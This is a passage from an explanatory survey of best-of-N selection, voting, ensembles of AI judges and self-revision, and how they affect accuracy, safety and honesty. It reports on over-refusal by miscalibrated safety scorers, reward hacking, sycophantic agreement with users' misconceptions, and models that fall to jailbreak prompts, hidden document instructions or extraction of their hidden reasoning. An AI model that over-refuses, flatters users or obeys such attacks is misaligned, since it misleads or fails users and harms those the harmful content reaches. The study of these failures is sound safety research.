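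The method weights the recorded outcome of each past response by the same density, N u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of fresh samples for the same prompt that the response outranks. This weight is how many times as often best-of-N selection would have returned the response as a single draw would. At N = 16, a response near the top gets a weight of about 16, and one in the middle gets about 0.0005. A second model predicts the outcomes of other responses, and the weighted records correct its errors. Large values of N are hard to evaluate because a few high-ranking responses carry nearly all the weight.

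For each N, the operator calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement over a single sample, adjusted for comparing several values of N. The operator then picks the N with the highest lower estimate, or N = 1 if none is positive. With enough data, the probability that the chosen N is no worse than a single sample is close to the chosen confidence level.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with three small models, including Qwen3.5-4B. With OASST as the scorer, average scores rose with N while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, always using 256 samples often did worse than using one, and the cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the best estimate. The guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so a chosen N can still make answers to some kinds of prompt worse. It also doesn't cover new prompts that differ from the past ones.

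### Several scorers can share a mistake

Another remedy is to score each response with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score. If three reward models each independently overrate 5% of bad responses, all three overrate the same one only 0.0125% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 5%. Khalaf and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

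AI judges clearly do share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five open models compare pairs of responses with two styles of prompt, which made ten judges. On 1,133 pairs with known answers, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The variance formula for correlated votes then gives an effective number of judges of

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

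Averaging the ten judges therefore reduced random variation about as much as averaging 3.5 independent ones would. This doesn't mean that three or four of these judges could replace all ten. Similarly, an earlier estimate found that nine judges were worth about two votes.

Stronger judges shared more of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right on about 92% of 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since three Gemini models, all from one company, had a lower correlation of 0.42 on the same pairs.

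Adding five weaker open models to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. But independent errors are useful only if the judges are also accurate enough, and a majority vote of the mixed group was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed group's majority vote was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

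These experiments compared pairs of responses, so they don't measure how well an ensemble of scorers performs in best-of-N selection. Errors that the scorers share could matter more there, because a larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a response every scorer overrates.

### When passing the tests is the score

In programming, the scorer is often a set of tests. The system writes programs until one passes, but a wrong program can pass if the tests don't cover the case it gets wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that these false positives limit accuracy however many programs the system writes, because more attempts don't change the chance that a passing program is wrong.

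This limit is much more serious for weak models. Suppose every correct program passes the tests and so do 5% of wrong ones. If a model writes a correct program 80% of the time, 99% of its passing programs are correct. For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, only 69% are, so even with unlimited attempts it can't match the stronger model's 80% on a single attempt. The real gap is probably wider, since Stroebl and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between a model's single-attempt accuracy and how many false positives it produces.

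On a single problem, accuracy among passing programs levels off rather than falling as attempts increase. But on a problem the model can't solve, every passing program is wrong. If 2% of its wrong programs pass, the system returns a wrong program 18% of the time after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. With fewer attempts, it would more often report that it found no solution, which is more useful to a programmer than a hidden bug. Developers can measure how often the system returns wrong programs by running its answers on tests that weren't used for selection.

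### Combining scores with votes

Majority voting avoids this kind of overoptimization because it doesn't use a learned score. A few polished wrong answers have little effect on the result. However, majority voting can't select a right answer that appears in only a minority of samples, while a good scorer can.

Hybrid methods try to combine the benefits of majority voting and best-of-N selection. *Majority of the Bests* repeats best-of-N selection on many random subsets of the samples and returns the answer that wins most often. If one wrong answer in a batch of 100 gets the highest score, ordinary best-of-N selection returns it. A random subset of ten includes that answer only about a tenth of the time, so it loses the final vote if the scorer ranks the other samples well. A correct answer can still win when only a minority of samples give it, because the final vote counts wins across subsets.

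This works when the system can tell which answers are the same. For free text, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, study a rule that chooses the response with the highest value of

score − β × (average distance to the other samples).

Another model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance between two responses depends on how much their lists differ. At β = 0, the rule is the same as best-of-N selection. With a very large β, it returns the most typical response regardless of score, much as a vote would, but without sorting responses into classes. At values in between, an unusual response needs a much higher score to be selected. The number of comparisons grows with the square of N, from 120 pairs at N = 16 to 32,640 at N = 256.

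Ichihara and colleagues analyse a randomised version of such penalties, which is equivalent to choosing the response distribution that does best under the worst plausible errors in the reward model. In experiments on two collections of everyday requests, the penalised methods did better than plain best-of-N selection in many settings. A much simpler penalty based on response length did as well as those methods or better. This suggests that part of the problem in those tests was the reward model's poor handling of length, which an operator can check for before building anything more complicated.

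## Does best-of-N selection make answers safer or more honest?

Best-of-N selection can make a kind of reply much more or less common, depending on the scorer. Suppose a model refuses a request in 10% of its samples. With 16 samples, a scorer that always ranks refusals highest returns a refusal 81% of the time, and one that always ranks them lowest almost never does. The first scorer makes the system safer if the request is harmful but causes over-refusal if the request is harmless. The same arithmetic applies to a flattering falsehood that appears in 10% of samples.

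### An early test with human attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to make AI assistants say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. The assistants came in three sizes and four types: a plain model, a model whose prompt contained examples of good behaviour, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and a model with a form of best-of-N selection that the paper calls rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 replies and a preference model (another name for a reward model) picked the two least harmful. The crowdworker saw both and marked the more harmful one.

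Showing two replies gives an attacker a second chance at a harmful answer, which most products wouldn't offer. If 90% of samples are harmful, at least one of two replies chosen at random is harmful 99% of the time. If a perfect scorer chooses the two replies from 16 samples, that figure falls to 51%, because both replies are safe whenever at least two of the 16 samples are safe.

The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, according to the attackers' own ratings. But the largest of them only tied with the largest model trained by reinforcement learning on an automatic harmlessness score. The preference model that computed this score had also selected the replies and guided the reinforcement learning, so the attackers' ratings are better evidence. Those ratings are still subjective, and reviewers who checked attacks on two of the other models often disagreed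 about whether an attack had worked.

Ganguli and colleagues believed that rejection sampling was safe largely because it favoured evasive replies. They formed this impression from reading conversations and did not count evasive replies. Their explanation is plausible, since a reply with little content is unlikely to be harmful. They had trained the preference model on helpfulness to discourage evasion, so if they were right, that training was not enough.

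### Selecting with a separate safety score

Some later systems score helpfulness with a reward model and harm with a separate cost model. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of combining these scores in best-of-N selection. One subtracts a multiple of each response's cost from its reward and picks the response with the highest result. The other gives a large penalty to any response whose total cost exceeds a fixed limit and ranks the rest by reward alone.

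They also tested their own method, InferenceGuard, which applies the limit while the model is still writing. It generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter, and repeats this until the responses are complete. In one version, a small network called a critic uses the model's internal state to predict whether the finished response will stay within the limit.

The table gives the share of responses within the cost limit, with the average reward in brackets. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 did.

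| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 29.5% (6.2) | 75.9% (5.8) |
| Best of 200, reward minus 5 × cost | 54.2% (5.3) | 85.8% (6.6) |
| Best of 200, cost limit | 60.1% (7.5) | 97.8% (9.0) |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% (6.8) | 100% (10.3) |

Both forms of selection helped, and the limit did better than the subtraction on safety and on reward. Subtracting the cost produced a lower average cost, but it gives credit for making an already safe answer even safer, which improves the average without increasing the number of safe answers.

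Increasing N from 200 to 500 raised the share of Alpaca's answers that were safe under the limit from 60.1% to only 65.7%. The paper's settings leave some doubt about whether the system selected whole responses or pieces of them. If it selected whole responses, it should fail only when all 500 exceed the limit. That would mean Alpaca produced nothing acceptable in 500 tries on about a third of the prompts, which no scorer can fix. InferenceGuard probably did better because it changes which responses the model writes. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (ICML 2026) finds that selection protects less when the candidates are alike.

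The same cost model selected InferenceGuard's responses and graded them, so the 100% result needs an independent check. Likewise, the theorem behind the "almost surely" in the paper's title guarantees only that responses stay within the cost limit under ideal optimisation, not that people would judge them safe.

Another method in the same comparison used the cost model to help choose every token. With this method, 98.4% of Beaver's responses met the limit, but the average reward dropped to about zero, and the published examples are barely grammatical. Such responses may well be harmless, but they aren't what an operator means by safe answers.

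Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, had a human expert judge the selected answers. They compared a model trained with their own method, CS-RLHF, with one trained with an older method, Safe-RLHF. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 80 prompts, and the system returned the one with the highest value of

reward − λ × max(0, cost − d),

where d is the cost limit and λ sets the size of the penalty. The expert judged 76 of the 80 answers from the CS-RLHF model safe, against 49 from the Safe-RLHF model.

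Most of this difference seems to come from the models rather than the selection. In another test with one response per prompt, people judged 93.6% of the CS-RLHF model's answers safe and 64.0% of the Safe-RLHF model's, compared with 95% and 61% for the best of ten. This comparison is rough because the prompts were different, and Pandit and colleagues don't report results for single responses to the same 80 prompts. Still, it gives no sign of a large benefit from choosing among ten.

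The paper also proves that if at least one candidate is within the limit, the largest possible reward is R, and λ is at least R/ε, then the selected response exceeds the limit by no more than ε. A larger excess would bring a penalty greater than R. The proof assumes that rewards are non-negative. If they can be as low as −R, λ must be at least 2R/ε. Like the theorem for InferenceGuard, this guarantee limits only the cost score, so a harmful response with a low cost score can still be selected.

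### Contamination and amplification

A cost limit is a kind of safety filter, and the reward model can still select any unsafe responses that pass it. Wachi and colleagues divide the resulting safety hacking into two stages. Contamination occurs when unsafe responses pass the filter, and amplification occurs when the reward model selects them more often than a random pick would. In the earlier example, contamination was 1% of samples, and selection raised the risk to at least 0.63 at N = 100.

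Wachi and colleagues also prove an upper bound. As in their lower bound, A and B are the probabilities that a sample passes the filter, scores above a chosen value s and is safe (A) or unsafe (B). The system returns a safe answer whenever at least one safe candidate beats s and no unsafe one does, so the risk is at most

1 − (1 − B)^N + (1 − A − B)^N.

For instance, with A = 0.05 and B = 0.0001, the risk at N = 100 is at most 0.016. The filter's overall error rate therefore isn't enough to predict the risk. An operator also needs to know whether safe or unsafe responses get more of the very highest scores.

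The paper illustrates this with a simulation in which 39% of samples were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were spread five times as widely for the unsafe responses as for the safe ones. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. When the spread was the same for both groups, unsafe answers disappeared by 32 samples, because the safe responses had a higher true reward.

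### The same samples with two reward models

The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork, ranked those that passed. The HarmBench classifier then decided which of the selected answers were unsafe. The table gives percentages of the cases in which at least one response passed the filter:

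| | Ranked by Beaver | Ranked by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, N = 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Unsafe answers, N = 256 | 13.4 | 6.8 |
| – because no safe response passed the filter | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| – because an unsafe response outscored the safe ones | 11.7 | 5.3 |

This test kept the samples fixed and changed only the scorer, as suggested earlier. Selection made answers less safe with one scorer and safer with the other. Beaver, the reward model from Safe-RLHF, scores helpfulness, while a separate cost model scores harm, so it isn't surprising that Beaver sometimes ranked a harmful but helpful response first.

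The rise with Beaver is far from the near-certainty in the theory because the theory concerns a single request on which unsafe responses score highest, and on many requests they don't. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma as the filter and kept Beaver as the scorer, an unsafe response scored highest in 35% of the cases where both safe and unsafe responses passed the filter.

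With ShieldGemma as the filter, unsafe answers rose from 12.1% at N = 1 to 14.8% at N = 256, an increase not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. But these percentages exclude requests for which the filter rejected every candidate, and the share of such requests fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. As a share of all requests, unsafe answers rose from about 10% to about 15%. A larger N gave the system more chances to find an answer that passed the filter, including on requests where it would otherwise have returned nothing.

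The absolute rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, whose error rate may be as large as the rates themselves. The contrast between the two reward models is more reliable because the labels were the same for both, although the classifier could still mislabel the answers one reward model scores highest more often than those the other does.

### Limiting selection can't repair the filter

Wachi and colleagues also tested a softer rule, which keeps the final choice close to a random pick among the responses that pass the filter. They call this coverage control. Let κ be the share of those responses that are unsafe. Give each response a weight equal to the number of times more likely the system is to return it than a random pick would be, and let C be the average squared weight under random picking. Then

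|risk − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)).

A random pick has C = 1, so its risk is exactly κ. If every response passes the filter, best-of-N selection has C = N²/(2N − 1), which is the average of the squared density N u^(N−1). At N = 256, C is about 128, and the formula allows almost any risk. The softer rule uses the pessimistic weights from the previous section, which keep C below a fixed value however large N is. For example, if κ = 0.09 and C = 1.02, the risk must lie between 0.05 and 0.13.

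The formula limits improvement as well as harm. Coverage control limits amplification because no response can become much more likely than it is under a random pick. But it can't remove contamination, because the unsafe responses have already passed the filter and the rule has no other way to identify them. Lowering κ itself requires a better filter. If the reward model ranks safe responses higher, limiting its influence makes the result worse. With Skywork at N = 256, the softer rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for ordinary selection.

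Wachi and colleagues suggest that methods which repeatedly steer the text towards high scores could amplify a filter's errors more strongly. They did not test this, and their theorems do not cover such methods. InferenceGuard is one of these methods, which is another reason to check its results with a different judge.

### The effect on over-refusal

A safety scorer that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones can make a system refuse too much. Pandit and colleagues tested the cost model from Safe-RLHF on 1,000 labelled responses. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own cost model, trained on the same data, flagged 526 of the unsafe responses and only 22 of the safe ones. They attribute part of the problem to the older model's sensitivity to certain words. It scored one refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called the requested act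 "dangerous and unethical".

They found the same pattern on XSTest, a collection that includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words. The older cost model accepted the Safe-RLHF model's answers to only 18 of these prompts, the new one accepted 225, and human judges accepted 221.

The damage such a scorer does depends on how the system uses it. Suppose the system uses it as a filter, returning only a response that passes, and it wrongly rejects 91% of safe responses. If its errors are independent, drawing ten samples instead of one reduces the share of harmless requests that go unanswered from 91% to 39%. But if the filter rejects any response containing a word that every sensible answer has to use, extra samples don't help.

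A system that only ranks responses doesn't need an accurate threshold. A cost model could score every response too high and still put them in the right order. The 422 false alarms are therefore a serious problem for a filter, but we can't tell from them how well the model would rank responses.

Selecting for the lowest cost also tends to favour refusals and other vague or evasive replies, because they contain little for a cost model to penalise. Adding a helpfulness score counteracts this. In the best-of-ten test by Pandit and colleagues, the expert judged 73 of the CS-RLHF model's 76 safe answers to be helpful, so most of those answers were not empty refusals.

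Neither Ganguli and colleagues nor Wachi and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests. A simple test would be to sample many replies to the harmless prompts in XSTest and compare how often the system refuses with one sample and with the best of 16. Using a model that already refuses some of these prompts would show whether the scorer raises or lowers the refusal rate.

### Sycophancy and the preference for agreeable answers

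Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If people prefer replies that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score agreement highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 such choices from data collected by Anthropic. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

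Sharma and colleagues then tested best-of-N selection by sampling 32 replies per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness and selecting among them with the preference model used to train Claude 2. This reduced two of their three measures of sycophancy, including how often the model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. That measure increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model.

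When the researchers put a request for truthful replies before the conversation being scored, the preference model consistently selected less sycophantic replies. Without that request, the selected answers were therefore more sycophantic than they needed to be, even where selection improved on a single sample. Changing the preference model's prompt also takes far fewer resources than training a new model.

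A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the user stated the misconception and a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies. Selection with the Claude 2 preference model made the answers more truthful overall, but on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies still agreed with the user. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies first would have lowered this to about 25%, the cases in which no reply corrected the user. The preference model therefore selected a truthful reply in only about a third of the cases where one was available.

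The preference model's scores depended heavily on how a correction was written. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Part of this difference may reflect a preference for fuller answers. The test was also harder than usual because the researchers had chosen each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 according to a related preference model. Selection from a large batch can also pick the most convincing version of a false claim by accident.

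Crowdworkers had similar trouble. They generally preferred replies that corrected the misconception, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, and they could not check facts online. Collecting more choices from people who cannot check the facts would probably teach a reward model the same mistakes.

These results concern models from 2023, and newer work suggests that the scorer is only part of the problem. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open models, using three benchmarks. Most of the sycophancy was present before the models were trained on preference comparisons. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The study did not test reward models or best-of-N selection, but it suggests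 that the answers a scorer selects from may already be sycophantic.

After training on example conversations alone, one of the models, SmolLM3, sided with the user's stated opinion in 91.8% of its replies on one benchmark. If that were the chance for every prompt, all 16 samples would side with the user 25% of the time, and even a perfect scorer would have to return one of them. The figure would be higher if the model always sided with the user on some prompts and rarely on others. Agreeing with an opinion isn't always dishonest, but where it is, best-of-N selection can help only if the model gives the honest answer at least occasionally and the scorer recognises it.

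## Does self-revision keep a model's refusals and honesty intact?

Majority voting and best-of-N selection can only choose among answers the model has already sampled. In self-revision, the model reads its answer and writes a new one, so it can produce a safe or honest answer even if the first was unsafe or dishonest. But revision can also remove a refusal or a true statement that was in the first answer. Which happens more often may depend on what the operator tells the model to look for.

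### One round with two kinds of critique

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, give an example of revision meant to remove harmful content. A user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model that Anthropic has trained only for helpfulness recommends an app. The researchers ask the model to identify how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It replies that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against breaking in.

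If the operator had asked only how to improve the answer, the obvious criticism would be that the draft names an app but doesn't explain how to use it. Adding that explanation would make the answer more harmful. If the draft had been a refusal, the obvious criticism would be that it doesn't answer the question.

Critique prompts also differ in whether they assume the answer is flawed. Bai and colleagues' prompt assumes it is harmful. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a neutral critic for multiple-choice questions. The model must not assume that the answer is right or wrong, may flag only specific errors, and otherwise writes "No errors found." A prompt that assumes harm should fix more unsafe drafts, which would raise b (unsafe drafts made safe) in the two-state chain. But it may also lead the model to change more answers that were fine. Those changes would raise a (safe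 drafts made unsafe) or turn helpful answers into refusals, which the chain doesn't count.

### Revision against a list of principles

Bai and colleagues used revision to produce training data, not to answer users. They had a model revise its replies to prompts designed to draw out harmful content over four rounds, each guided by a principle picked at random from 16 they had written about harm. A preference model trained on human comparisons scored the results. Harmlessness scores rose with every round, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers read examples and judged that the first revision removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warn that the preference model is less reliable at high scores, so the continued rise may mean little.

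The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewrite, small models did worse, while large models did about as well as they had with a critique. For large models, the instruction to remove harm seems to matter more than the quality of the critique.

Again judging from examples, the revised answers were rarely evasive and tended to discuss the sensitive topic and explain the objection. But Bai and colleagues revised only the replies to prompts meant to cause harm, and used unrevised answers for ordinary requests, so their experiment can't show whether self-revision causes over-refusal. The falling helpfulness score doesn't show this either, because even a good refusal of a harmful request is unhelpful to the person who made it.

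### Revising only the drafts that a filter flags

Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, applied the idea at answer time to two open models with little safety training. They collected 619 jailbreak prompts and generated 2,623 replies per model. A separate model scored each draft for harm, and the models revised only the drafts it flagged. One round of revision reduced attack success from 74.1% to 2.0% for Starling-7B and from 79.7% to 5.3% for Zephyr-7B. SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over altered prompts, left attack success at about 48% for both models.

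These figures mean that one round made 97% of Starling's unsafe drafts safe, and 93% of Zephyr's. The other rate, a, was zero by design, because the system never revised a draft that the cost model classified as safe. But the same cost model determined which attacks had succeeded, so a harmful draft that it missed would skip revision and count as safe. Replies also stopped after 128 tokens, so the test couldn't detect harm that would have appeared later.

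Zephyr's attack success was 1.4% after ten rounds. It would have been practically zero if every unsafe draft had the same 93% chance of repair in every round. The first round fixes the easy cases and leaves drafts that are much harder to repair, so an operator who extrapolates from it will overestimate what later rounds can fix.

Most failures happened during rewriting. The model's criticism was correct, but the jailbreak prompt was still in its context, and the model followed the prompt's instructions again. Kim and colleagues therefore presented the original prompt and the draft as data to edit, which lowered attack success after one round to 0.5% for Starling and 1.8% for Zephyr. They also had to begin the criticism for the models with words that presuppose a problem, because the models sometimes failed to criticize a harmful draft that did what the user asked.

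Self-revision's effect on helpfulness is unclear. Starling's safe answers got an average reward model score of 4.5 without revision and 4.2 with it, while Zephyr's averaged 5.0 without and 5.4 with. These averages cover different prompts, because the scores with revision include only answers that were harmful at first. Kim and colleagues also asked three people to compare revised answers with those of a safer model, but the three agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

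### Checking while the model writes

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes Progressive Self-Reflection, a method that checks an answer while the model is still writing it. Every 32 tokens, the software pauses the model and adds a sentence about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. It then compares the probabilities that the model gives to those two words. If "harmful" is more likely, the software goes back to the last checkpoint that passed, and the model continues from there or gives a safe fallback reply. The judgement comes from the model's own probabilities, so the method needs no separate filter.

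The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent. The first two columns show attack success on two collections of prompts, and the last two show accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Checks per reply | HEx-PHI | Language-game prompts | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 88.6 | 79.8 | 60.8 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 85.2 | 79.3 | 60.9 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 73.9 | 78.8 | 60.0 |
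| 8 | 6.6 | 60.3 | 81.7 | 60.9 |
| Until the reply ends | 5.9 | 46.2 | 80.7 | 61.2 |

The starting rate of 77.5% is high because this version of HEx-PHI begins the reply in a harmful direction. On five other collections of harmful requests, the unprotected model's rate was 7% or less. Going back is particularly useful when a reply starts badly, which probably explains why a single check removed 86% of the successful attacks.

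Each added check covers the next 32 tokens of the answer rather than revising the same draft again, so eight checks cover the first 256 tokens. Defence against language-game prompts, which disguise the request, improved slowly as the checks covered more of the answer, probably because the replies look harmless at first. Even with checks throughout, almost half of these attacks succeeded. Phan and colleagues point out that the method can catch only what the model itself classifies as harmful.

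Accuracy on ordinary questions rose or fell by a point or two, with no sign of an overall decline. But school arithmetic and exam questions rarely look dangerous, so they are a weak test of whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as questions about medicines or locks, would be a better test, but the study includes no set of them. Some of the remaining "violations" were answers to questions that a model arguably should answer. One asked how to reduce taxable income with tax shelters, and the model recommended retirement accounts. Reducing the violation rate to zero on such a benchmark would mean refusing reasonable requests.

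The checks also take time, so Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many each prompt needs. With this network, Llama took about 4,000 seconds to summarise a set of ordinary conversations, and 8% of attacks succeeded in a separate test. Checking every reply once took 4,822 seconds, and 10% of attacks succeeded.

### Does the kind of critique explain the conflicting results?

The results so far fit the distinction. Revision aimed at reducing harm made answers much safer in all three studies, as it did for the vision-language model that checked its drafts against a policy. When Yang, Yi and colleagues had a small Qwen model revise its replies without any mention of safety, more replies went from safe to unsafe than from unsafe to safe.

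But the studies also started from different drafts. In the two-state chain, the same instruction can make a model safer if it usually complies with harmful requests and less safe if it usually refuses them. Kim and colleagues started from unsafe drafts, as did Phan and colleagues in their main test.

The starting point can't explain the size of the improvements, though. A repair rate above 90% is far higher than random changes would produce, so the model must be moving consistently towards safety. This is good evidence that an instruction to remove harm repairs unsafe drafts. The evidence that a general instruction ruins refusals at a high rate is weaker, because small Qwen models may just change their answers often and have more refusals to lose. Testing both kinds of critique on the same drafts would separate these explanations, but none of these studies does so.

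The choice of which drafts to revise matters as well as the revision instruction. Kim and colleagues never revised safe drafts, and Phan and colleagues let the model continue unless it judged its own text harmful. An operator who instead sends every answer through a prompt that presupposes harm could easily turn useful answers into warnings.

### Longer reasoning before a single answer

Reasoning models can reconsider their answers before the user sees anything. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in several ways while varying how long the models reasoned. The clearest tests had an unambiguous rule, such as solving a sum while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker tried to change the answer. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero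 in many of these tests, although nobody had trained the models against these attacks.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average rests on only 20 successful prompts, too few to distinguish the middle three levels. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning roughly halved the attackers' success rate, but it remained far above the near-zero rates on sums.

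Zaremba and colleagues report several exceptions:

- On ambiguous requests for harmful information, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level. It often removed the sign of bad intent, after which an answer might not break the model's policy at all. More thought can't settle a question that the policy leaves open.
- Some attacks made the model reason less, which removed the protection. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
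- At a given setting, the replies with the longest reasoning were usually more vulnerable than typical ones. The model may have got stuck in unproductive loops, or the most difficult prompts may have caused both the long reasoning and the failure.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models, using between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Longer reasoning helped the models ignore instructions hidden in documents. For example, the share that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70% at every length. GPT-4o-mini judged the refusals.

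The picture changed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. The measured refusal of harmful requests then dropped by 20% to 40% as the reasoning got longer, because a model can write out harmful details while deciding not to give them. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability q of being the first harmful one, a chain of L tokens contains harmful material with a probability of at least

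1 − (1 − q)^L.

With q = 0.0001, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The measured drop was much smaller, so the risk per token can't be that uniform, but some increase in risk with length is hard to avoid because adding text can't remove harmful text already there.

The same reasoning applies to self-revision if users can see the drafts. Someone who reads all of them gets something unsafe unless the first draft is safe and every revision keeps it safe. After k rounds, the probability of at least one unsafe draft is

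1 − (1 − p)(1 − a)^k.

In the running example, with p = 0.2, a = 0.05 and four rounds, the chance that at least one draft is unsafe is 35%, although the last draft is unsafe only 9.5% of the time. Revision therefore protects users only if the system withholds the earlier drafts, and hiding text isn't a complete solution. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1 models at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

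### Do models that are already robust gain more?

Longer reasoning helped OpenAI's models much less against doctored images. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that this is because a model can follow a safety instruction only if it still understands the input. They therefore expect extra computation to help most when the training data resembles the parts of the attacked input. In one test, adding an instruction to ignore text inside an image made the attack much harder on a model with extensive training against doctored images, but didn't protect a model without such training.

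McDonald and colleagues tested vision-language models under image attacks, so their results don't directly cover text jailbreaks. The self-reflection results show that a model can benefit without being "already robust" in the sense of resisting attacks from the start. With checks throughout, attack success on HEx-PHI fell from 89.4% to 5.5% for the plain version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had little or no safety training. The model could apparently recognise harmful text when prompted to check for it. The results on disguised language-game prompts fit the hypothesis better for the Instruct version, which kept failing on text whose harm it didn't recognise.

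### Reconsidering a correct answer

Requests to check an answer for mistakes are general critique in its purest form, and they often make answers less truthful. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer, review their answers and answer again, without outside information. Answer keys determined what was correct. The table gives accuracy in percent:

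| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop on GSM8K after one round amounts to eight questions. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be noise. The wrong options on that test sound plausible, and the researchers suggest that the review prompt pushed the model towards a different option.

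Earlier work had reported gains because it used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA this way, but much of that gain could come from guessing. Each question has five options, so a model that learns its answer is wrong and picks randomly among the untried ones would correct half of its errors in two rounds, raising its accuracy to 87.9%. Like the cost model in *Break the Breakout*, the answer key ensured that the system never revised an answer that was already good. Operators can use a cost model in practice, whereas if they had the answer key, they wouldn't need the language model.

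*MatSciBench* (2025) finds the same weakness on harder material, a set of materials-science problems. When five models without extended reasoning corrected their own answers, they made 342 worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as the two-state chain would predict, since models start with more right answers on easy questions and revision can make those wrong.

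### Losing an argument

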